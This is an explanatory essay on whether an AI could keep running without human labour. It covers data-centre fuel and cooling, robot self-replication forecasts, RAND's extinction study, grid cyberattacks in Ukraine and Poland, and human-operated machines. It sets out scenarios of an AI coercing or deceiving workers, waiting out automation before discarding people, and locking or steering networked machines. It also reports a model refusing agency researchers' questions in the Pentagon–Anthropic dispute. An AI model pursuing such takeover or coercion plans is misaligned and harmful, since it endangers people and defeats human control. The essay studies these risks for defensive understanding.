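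Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts, and its staff, electricity supplier and everyone who delivers to it stop work at noon on a Monday. Nobody has tried this, so the times below are rough estimates based on how such equipment normally works.

If human labour stopped, the chips would keep running at first, and automatic controls would keep adjusting the power stations to match demand. Coal stations would probably have problems first, because they need people to keep the coal moving. Other stations might run until a fault shut them down, and each shutdown would put more strain on the rest. The grid might collapse within hours or last a few days, and restarting it would take engineers.

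When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. A litre of diesel yields about 3.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the site burns

100,000 / 3.8 ≈ 26,000 litres an hour

or about 18 tanker loads a day. Sites commonly store enough for one to three days. If the grid failed on Tuesday and the tanks held two days' fuel, the data centre would go dark on Thursday.

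Cooling could stop it sooner. A cabinet of recent AI chips can give off about 120 kilowatts of heat. Water absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per litre for each degree it warms, so if the water may warm by 10 degrees, the cabinet needs

120 / (4.2 × 10) ≈ 2.9 litres a second

If the coolant stops flowing, the chips switch themselves off within minutes to avoid damage. Operators install spare pumps for this reason, but some sites also take water from the town supply, and the town's pumps need electricity too.

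An AI that saw this coming could make two days' diesel last about 200 days by shutting down 99 per cent of the load. It would have to switch from one generator to the next, since each needs an oil change after a few hundred hours. Stored diesel also gradually spoils. A few servers attached to solar panels might run for years. Some copies of the AI could therefore keep running for a while after people had died out, but they would have no way to replace a broken chip.

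If the grid stayed up and only the data centre's own staff left, repairs would matter more than fuel. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faults in the chips and their memory caused more than half. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. If every chip fault had destroyed a chip, about 10 per cent of the chips would have been lost each year, and half would be gone after six or seven years. Restarting probably fixed many of the faults, so the chips would last longer than that. A coolant leak or a clogged filter would probably shut down whole rooms first.

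### Ten years or fifty

Cotra told Asterisk that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. In January she had written that it might come within five. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never arrive.

Lee has spent years reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had watched lunch-delivery robots from the company Starship and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. This is a good warning against forecasting from a demonstration. It is weaker evidence about chip factories because, as Collier pointed out, automating one is worth far more than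 automating lunch delivery.

They also disagreed about whether today's humanoids are limited more by their bodies or their control software. Lee thinks robot hands are far behind human ones, partly for the reasons Brooks gives about touch. Cotra suspects that the software is the bigger problem. Having a skilled person steer the robot can help settle this, since the robot's body is capable of any job the person can do that way. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses this test to support Cotra's view. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers.

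This shows that simple hands can do a lot. But Binder writes that remote control was worth using only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that the hands were slow or expensive compared with sending somebody. Lee concedes that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs, and the robots could then do most jobs.

Lee puts at least as much weight on repair. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week may be useful in a laboratory but useless to an economy. Suppose that a robot works W hours before it breaks, and that mending it, including making the spare parts, takes R hours of robot work. The share of the robots' time left for anything else is

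1 − R/W

If robots break down after 100 hours of work and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, 80 per cent of their working time is left for other tasks. If each repair takes more than 100 hours, the fleet shrinks until no robots work. An owner with human mechanics can tolerate a high ratio of repair time to working time, but a self-sufficient AI could not. Lee accepted that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep repairing and replacing them, but he thinks it would need vastly more.

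Cotra asked whether a steady doubling in robot production would be a trend worth extrapolating, as it was for solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said that reliability doesn't improve predictably. Ten years ago the software of Waymo, the self-driving car company, handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent, which means cutting failures to a hundredth of their earlier rate. Lee expects that it will take another 10 to 20 years after the first robot with all the necessary abilities exists before there are 100 million or a billion of them.

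Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which somewhat supports Cotra's view, although most of those robots entertain people or collect data. Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person doing the rest. Cotra would look at whether machines of any kind take over more of the chain, and whether robot hands improve.

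Unwritten know-how may be the hardest part of the question to settle. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular defect. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

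TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, offers a partial test of Lee's claim that textbooks are not enough. In 2023 it delayed its first Arizona factory, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan. The factory was producing chips by the end of 2024. Lee is therefore right, but the experts passed on what they knew in a few years. They had to be alive and willing to teach, which fits Cotra's picture of an AI that learns from people before it can do without them.

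Cotra also thinks a very intelligent AI might do without robots by directing people and machines in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee does not rule it out, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. There is no trend to extrapolate, so any estimate depends almost entirely on how fast one thinks a superhuman intelligence could invent things.

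Cotra and Lee came closest to agreeing on a weaker milestone, an AI that runs a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. Lee thought this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra wondered whether a few thousand such people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee said no, because the jobs are too varied and too spread out.

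### Robots that build robots

Much of the gap between ten years and fifty depends on how fast robots could multiply. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis for the research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then automated factories build robots that build more and better factories. Finally, nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) takes over the work, and total physical labour could double in days.

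If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, after t years it is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so the assumption about T decides nearly everything:

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production from 2022 to 2025 continues (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | 5 years |
| Fully automated economy using American methods of 2017 (Binder) | about 1 year | about 10 years |
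| The same economy without fossil fuels (Binder) | closer to 2 years than 1 | 15 to 20 years |
| Final stage (Davidson and Hadshar) | days | weeks |

The first row comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this row because it starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

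Binder's figure rests on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could also make robot workers, the economy could put nearly all its output into expanding, and Binder uses the tables to calculate how fast it could then double. Reinvesting only half of output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because few robots exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

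All of this assumes an AI that can do any human cognitive work, and Binder says current systems are not close. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that even a doubling every few months could be conservative, since some organisms copy themselves in days. Living things prove that fast copying is possible, but a bacterium builds itself from simple chemicals around it, while a robot needs parts from a chip factory that took years to build.

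Denain and Rivière look at the years before robots help much with building robots, and assume that ordinary people run the factories. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Dexterous hands, which worry Lee, could at least triple the number of these scarce parts in each robot. To build 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 people to construct them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think companies could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

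Binder answers the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good answer about growth, but an AI that wanted to be rid of people would still need them for the remaining task. If that task were repairing power lines, even an economy 20 times as large as today's would stop without people to do it. Fast growth can therefore come many years before AI is self-sufficient.

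### RAND's extinction study

Vermeer's RAND team published its full study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Of its three scenarios, the team dismissed only nuclear war as a route to extinction, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). It could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely route. It judged that heating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases was a true extinction threat, though AI's role in this was unclear.

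The team's four requirements are the goal, control of key physical systems, persuasion or deception, and survival without human maintainers. The last is easiest to understand in the case of disease. As a disease spread, the people who run power stations and data centres would fall ill with everyone else. The AI would still have to reach isolated survivors, and by then, according to the study, the infrastructure it now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The data-centre example suggests this could take only days.

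The requirement that an AI be able to survive without people fits the climate scenario less well. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the greenhouse gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep trapping heat after the last server had failed. The Sociable also leaves this requirement out of the minimum capabilities it lists for that scenario, although it is on the general list. An AI willing to stop existing along with the people it killed might therefore need only the other three capabilities. It would still need many human workers to run a vast chemical industry without anyone noticing.

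### Does needing people make an AI safe?

In 2026, an AI needs human technicians to keep running. Many people find this reassuring because it gives the AI a reason not to kill them. However, this dependence protects people only if the AI aims to keep running, recognises what it needs to do so, and can't get the labour by force or deception.

An AI might easily be wrong about what it needs. If Lee is right about unwritten know-how, much of what keeps a chip factory running is not in any document, and an AI might discover this only after the people who had that knowledge were dead. Its dependence on them would not have protected them, because it would not have known about it. A cautious AI would wait until it had tested its robots thoroughly, and people might notice the tests.

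The larger problem is that an AI could force people to work. Plantation owners in the Caribbean depended completely on the labour of the people they enslaved, and this did not protect those people from violence or early death. The owners' dependence did give enslaved people some power. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, about half a million enslaved people made up roughly nine-tenths of the population, and they overthrew their owners in a war that began in 1791. But they could see who was oppressing them, whereas someone who gets a normal wage from a normal company might keep a rogue AI's power supply running for years without knowing it.

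Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry. It could keep people working for as long as it needed them, build robots in the meantime, and decide later what to do with everyone. People would then lose power before they stopped being necessary, not after, as the reassuring argument assumes. This assumes that the AI could keep control for all that time, which is the main difficulty.

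The protection also covers fewer people than it seems to. If 30 million people were enough to keep AI running, that would be about one person in 270, leaving aside whoever feeds them. The number matters more as it falls:

| People needed | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 270 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |

If one person in 10,000 would knowingly work for a rogue AI, because of money, fear or conviction, that would be 800,000 people. That would be too few for an AI that needed 30 million workers, but might be enough for one that needed 100,000, if they had the right skills or could follow instructions through an earpiece. Cotra similarly argues that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people. Lee's objection about places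 also applies, since volunteers in London could not do the work at a mine in Chile.

As fewer workers are needed, everyone else also loses bargaining power. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people. Full automation could put every government in that position. This would weaken people even under human rulers, and if an AI later took over from those rulers, people could no longer stop anything by refusing to work.

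An AI could hardly build a self-sufficient industry in secret. Lee pointed out that even the permit for a large factory would bring questions from local officials. But the AI might not have to build the industry itself. If Cotra and Binder are right about the profits from automation, companies will automate the mines and factories, and an AI could wait until they had finished.

One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots dexterous enough to do repairs, so that computers would always need people. Another proposed allowing such robots only if an on-site operator controlled them, with at most ten robots per operator. The first reader replied that inspectors can recognise a dexterous hand more easily than a hidden wireless connection, but admitted that the ban would have a huge economic cost. The ban would also have to apply everywhere. Binder thinks some country would eventually allow the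 robots and become vastly richer within a few years.

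## Whether human-operated machines restore the balance

Most of the world's strongest machines have a person at the controls. Nobody needs to wrestle a robot, the argument goes, if somebody can drive a bulldozer over it. This tool argument depends on five premises:

1. People possess powerful machines.
2. These machines make up for the weakness of human bodies.
3. People would keep control of the machines during a conflict.
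4. People could keep them fuelled, repaired and coordinated.
5. The AI would not gain more from the same tools than people do.

### Owning machines and being strong

Few individuals own a crane or know how to work one, and most heavy equipment belongs to mining companies, hauliers, builders and armies. This would matter less in the defence of a city, because the defenders would include its building firms and its army. Many people also operate heavy vehicles for a living, including about two million heavy lorry drivers in the United States. The owners would still have to agree on what to do with their machines, which could take time.

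Machines make up for weak muscles. An ordinary excavator digs about as much in a day as 200 people with shovels. But its operator is as easy to hurt as before and has to climb out to eat and sleep. A bulldozer doesn't protect its driver from an engineered disease, or from a message that tricks him into driving to the wrong place. The argument that machines make up for human weakness therefore holds only for digging, hauling and knocking things down.

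### From the shovel to the drone

Control is harder to defend, because software now passes on many of the commands that operators give. How much an intruder could change depends on the machine. These five run from the least dependent on software to the most:

| Machine | What links the person to the moving parts | What an intruder could change | What the person could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | A handle | Nothing | Dig |
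| Old tractor with mechanical controls | Rods, cables and hydraulic pipes | Nothing, unless the owner has added satellite guidance | Drive, plough and stop the engine |
| Modern car with electronic steering or braking | Usually a steel shaft and brake fluid, with computers adjusting the force | Engine power, steering help, braking on some models | Usually steer and brake with more effort |
| Networked excavator | Joysticks that send signals to a computer, which opens hydraulic valves | Whether it starts, how the arm responds | Stop the engine and, on many models, lower the arm, but not dig |
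| Remotely operated drone | A radio link and a flight computer | Nearly everything | Little, unless a separate radio channel still works |

In most cars with electric power steering, a motor adds its turning force to the driver's:

total torque = driver's torque + motor's torque

Suppose turning the wheels of a parked car takes 30 newton-metres at the steering wheel, of which the motor supplies 27 and the driver 3. If an intruder switches the motor off, the driver has to supply all 30, which is hard but possible for many people, and steering takes less force once the car is moving. A motor that pushed the wrong way would be more dangerous than one that was switched off. Some newer vehicles, such as Tesla's Cybertruck, have no shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so their backup is more motors and computers.

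Researchers who hacked a Jeep in 2015 gained only partial control of it. They cut the power to its wheels on a motorway, but the journalist driving coasted to an exit and got the gears working again by restarting the engine. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only while the car was in reverse.

Drivers can rely less on newer farm and building machines, because some can be locked remotely. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian soldiers had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, where it would not start because somebody had locked it remotely. An AI that got into a manufacturer's system could presumably lock legally owned machines the same way. Mechanics can sometimes undo such a lock. Also in 2022, a hacker called Sick Codes showed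 that he could take over the computer in a John Deere tractor, but he needed direct access to its circuit board, so people would have to repeat the job on each machine.

Drones have no mechanical fallback. In 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite-navigation signals to a small hovering helicopter. Its computer calculated that the helicopter was rising and flew it downwards, until a safety pilot took over by radio. The pilot could do that only because the team had not interfered with the radio link.

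Fixed equipment has similar weaknesses. Many industrial controllers now have built-in web pages, and Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide code in one. When an engineer logs in to manage the plant, the code runs in the engineer's browser and sends commands under the engineer's name, without needing the password. The attacker can therefore operate the machinery while an engineer with full permissions is at the controls.

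All these machines are easier to disable than to operate remotely. An intruder could immobilise a thousand excavators with one command, but digging a trench with one of them takes cameras, precise control of the arm and some skill. People are therefore more likely to find their machines disabled than used against them.

### The Ukrainian grid attack of 2015

A manual fallback is a way to run equipment by hand when nobody can trust its computers or network. Crews in Ukraine had to use one on 23 December 2015, after hackers got control of three electricity distribution companies.

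The hackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by an electricity-industry information centre and a security training firm. They had emailed Word and Excel files to office staff. Anyone who opened a file and agreed to run the small program inside it installed BlackEnergy 3, malware that gave the hackers remote access. The hackers stole passwords, logged into the control networks as employees, and learned to use three different control systems. They probably also rehearsed on their own equipment.

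At about 3:30 p.m., operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. A second company lost substations at about the same time, and the third about half an hour later. About 225,000 customers lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations lost at more than 50. E-ISAC and SANS give at least 27 and suspect that this is too low, which it must be, because their own report lists 30 at one company.

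The hackers also tried to keep the power off. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so the control rooms could not close the breakers again. They wiped computers with a program called KillDisk and set some backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's call centre, so customers could not report that their lights were out.

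People could still close the breakers by hand. The substations had manual controls from Soviet times, as E&E News reported in 2016, and crews drove out and used them to restore power within six hours. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand.

The crews had several advantages that an AI might take away. The hackers had opened the breakers without damaging them and had attacked only three companies. The roads were open, the trucks had fuel, and the rest of the grid was working. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small part of the country.

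Staff numbers also matter. If S substations each need a visit of h hours, including the drive, and C crews share the work, restoring power takes about

S × h / C

hours. With 50 substations, two-hour visits and 25 crews, that is four hours. A company with five crews would need 20. It might then have to keep somebody at important substations for weeks, and covering one post day and night takes four or five employees.

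A more automated grid might lack the handles, the crews and the people who know which breaker to close. Its operators also might not be able to tell whether closing one was safe. Substations contain relays, which detect faults and cut off the line, and many relays are now small computers. If an intruder had altered them, a crew could reconnect a damaged line without any working protection. Michael Assante of SANS asked in E&E News how a company would restore its grid if it no longer trusted its own devices. He and two colleagues wanted simple, non-programmable backups for the most important equipment, and more employees like "Fred", who used to sleep at a substation and change settings when told to.

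Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better software was a step backward. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, said that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread across several states. Thomas's advice makes sense for preventing ordinary attacks, but a fallback is for when prevention has failed. Defenders should plan for that failure when their opponent is very good at finding flaws in software.

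### What operators can still do by hand

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The hackers damaged control devices in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. According to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the farms kept producing electricity, but the grid company could not monitor or control them as intended.

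That was a mild outcome, partly because nobody urgently needed to change what the farms were doing. Such substations usually have no staff (Security Affairs, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*), so somebody would have had to drive to each one to make a change. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in August that hackers had attacked a second heating plant in December 2025, through a private mobile data network. Companies use such networks to keep equipment off the public internet, so hackers may be able to reach a machine that looks isolated.

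Governments have started asking operators of essential services to prepare for long periods of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to keep services running for three months with their vital systems cut off from all other networks. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, launched an initiative with the same name in May 2026. It wants operators to plan for weeks or months of isolation and to practise switching to manual processes, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It also wants them to assume that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already have some access.

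These targets don't show that operators can meet them, and they aren't binding, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Officials felt the need to issue them, which suggests they don't expect most operators to be ready. Earlier advice, from the US team that interviewed the companies after the Ukrainian attack, is closer to what operators would need in a conflict with an AI. The team told operators to plan on the assumption that their control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process" (CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*).

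People's skills are harder to check than a machine's handles. The best-known recent measurement of skills comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The drop came within months, but the study was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

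An older experiment suggests that people who rely on automation lose mental skills before manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, although many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If the same is true of power companies, a new employee could learn to close a breaker in an afternoon, but the staff would no longer know which one to close.

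### Fuel, phones and spare parts

An AI could stop human-operated machines by disrupting their supply of fuel and parts. A mid-sized excavator burns perhaps 15 litres of diesel an hour, so 1,000 of them working eight hours a day need 120,000 litres daily, or about four tanker loads. Filling stations need electricity for their pumps, tanker drivers need to know where to go, and mechanics need parts from warehouses that run on software.

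In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), Brian Jackson of RAND warns about failures that spread in this way. He applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that small failures in complex systems with little slack combine in ways nobody foresaw. He expects damaging AI incidents, mostly far short of catastrophe, to become a normal part of life, and argues that countries should invest in recovering from them.

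On 28 April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off trains, card payments and much of the mobile network within minutes, though no attacker caused it. Engineers restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning, using hydroelectric stations that can run without outside power and electricity from France and Morocco. The recovery shows that people can coordinate a large repair with poor communications, at least when trained staff have a plan and neighbouring countries can supply electricity. An attack on all of Europe would have taken away that help.

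The AI would suffer from the same fuel shortages, since its data centres also run on delivered diesel once the grid fails. It would have to cut off fuel to human-operated machines without cutting off its own, which is difficult as long as both depend on the same refineries, roads and drivers.

### Handing over the controls

People can also lose control of a machine by handing that control to software. An army that lets software choose targets can react faster and needs fewer operators. If that software later turned against the army, it would not have to hack into the machines, because it would already be choosing their targets.

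In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the rules for autonomous weapons. The revised version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every shot. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon.

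The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some of them, such as systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive therefore slows a handover to autonomous weapons and makes somebody responsible for it, but the Department of Defense can still decide to make it.

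In 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over who should set the limits. The department wanted the company's model Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. Since the directive allows autonomous weapons after a review, "all lawful uses" would have included them.

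Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts that US forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In March, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which let the department bar its products from military contracts.

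The department gave reliability as its reason too. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes an interview in which Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he described is much wider than the two refusals MeriTalk describes, so the sides may not agree on what the terms said.

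In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government asked the court to deny the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

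As part of its reasoning, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The same is true of any trained model. An army that puts one in charge of a weapon also gets whatever tendencies the training left in it, including ones the developers never intended or noticed. Engineers cannot inspect a model's goals as reliably as they can measure the wear on a gearbox.

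Anthropic's terms would have kept its model out of fully autonomous weapons, but the army could still have acquired such weapons because the department can buy a model from another company. One can also reasonably argue that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide how their weapons work. That still means relying on the government to keep people in charge when an opponent's weapons react faster.

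Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of firms using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five said it had a mature way to govern them. A handover can happen without anyone intending it, because a dispatcher who has accepted the software's suggestions a thousand times may have stopped checking them.

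### What an AI would gain from the same tools

An excavator might be more useful to an AI than to people. A construction firm needs a trained operator for each machine and shift. An AI could run a copy of one operator program on every machine it controlled, work through the night and update all the copies at once when the plan changed. It may or may not handle each machine better than a human operator would.

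But an AI can use only the machines that accept commands from a computer and have sensors to show what is around them. People can use those machines and the old ones as well. Suppose that a share s of all machines is connected to a network, and that the AI takes over a share c of the connected machines and disables a further share d. Then

AI's share = s × c

people's share = 1 − s × (c + d)

Two invented examples show how much the balance depends on what owners buy. If half of all machines are connected, and the AI can steer 2 per cent of those and disable 60 per cent, it controls 1 per cent of all machines and people keep 69 per cent. If 95 per cent are connected, and the AI can steer 30 per cent of those and disable 60 per cent, it controls 28.5 per cent and people keep 14.5 per cent. People could therefore lose their advantage through several years of ordinary purchases, without any fighting.

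The premise that heavy machines need human operators probably holds today. Few excavators or lorries can do a day's work without a person, so an AI that took control of them could do little beyond switching them off. Self-driving tractors and mine trucks are exceptions, and there are more of them every year.

### Exoskeletons and brain implants

Some people hope to improve the operator as well as the machine. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, should eventually help people keep up with AI. Others suggest exoskeletons, frames that people wear to support or strengthen their movements.

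The measured effects of exoskeletons are useful but small. De Looze and colleagues (2016) reviewed tests of industrial models and found that unpowered ones reduced back muscle activity by 10 to 40 per cent during lifting and holding. Slade and colleagues (2022) found that people wearing a powered boot that adapts to its wearer walked 9 per cent faster and used 17 per cent less energy over a given distance, about the benefit of taking off a nine-kilogram backpack. The American company Sarcos built a full-body suit for lifting 90 kilograms, but in 2023 it gave up selling robot hardware to concentrate on software. Even a suit that doubled a labourer's output, from 75 watts to 150, would give the wearer less than a seven-hundredth of an excavator's power.

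Brain implants have helped paralysed people a great deal. Card and colleagues (2024) gave a man with motor neurone disease an implant that turned his attempts to speak into text, at about 32 words a minute and with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. Neuralink's first patient reached about 8 bits per second selecting targets on a screen by thought, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. These devices restore part of what an uninjured person can already do, and none has let a healthy person communicate faster than they could with a keyboard or their voice.

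There may be a reason for that. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words of five letters a minute, which is 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces

10 letters per second × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

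The senses take in many millions of times as much information as people express through speech and movement. Zheng and Meister conclude that the bottleneck is inside the brain, and that most of the capacity of a faster connection from brain to machine would go unused. Their estimate of this output depends on how one counts information, and skilled movement may involve more than they allow for, but results from the implants tested so far give no reason to doubt the general point.

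A faster connection would shorten only the time it takes to send a decision. If a dispatcher needs ten minutes to decide where the repair crews should go and ten seconds to type the order, a perfect implant saves ten seconds out of 610. It also doesn't help two companies agree on who gets the last crew. The Ukrainian operators watched the breakers open and could not close them because somebody else controlled the mouse. Stronger arms or faster typing would not have changed that. The operators needed to know which substations were down, which equipment they could still trust and whom to send.

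Powered suits and implants also contain computers, so by the ranking's standard they belong closer to the drone than to the shovel. A worker whose suit locks up is weaker than one without a suit.

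## Human operators against autonomous machines in races, air combat and war

If people and an AI had equal machines, the result would depend on which side controlled them better. Drone racing comes close to testing this. A racing drone is a small aircraft with four rotors. A human pilot steers it by radio from the ground, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera, while an autonomous drone is steered by its onboard computer. Both fly the same course and must pass through square gates in the right order, at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h.

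### Swift against three champions

In 2022, researchers from the University of Zurich and Intel raced Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 25 races. Each was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise. All the drones had the same weight, shape and motors.

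Swift carried a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. One program used their data to estimate the drone's position, and a neural network turned the estimate into flight commands. Researchers had trained the network by trial and error in a simulator, which they corrected with measurements from real flights.

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Four of its ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. If Swift and the pilots had been equally good, Swift would have had about a one in five chance of winning at least 15 of the 25 races, so the score alone doesn't prove that it was better. Its best race time, half a second faster than any pilot's, is stronger evidence.

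The researchers had chosen the hall and the equipment, and had collected some of the training data with motion capture, which uses cameras around a room to measure exactly where a drone is. TU Delft, whose own team raced later, considers this very different from a competition in which the organisers control the track and the drones.

### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The Delft team won such a competition on 11 and 12 April 2025, at the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the race as two laps through 11 gates in an indoor hall, each gate with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and banned external positioning systems.

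The Delft drone beat three former world champions in three knockout heats. It finished the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent completed the course. The official results give no finishing time for either drone in the final. The Delft drone was clearly faster (its second opponent finished a later heat in 19.71 seconds), but it also won because the pilots crashed or dropped out. Three heats are too few to show how often pilots would do so.

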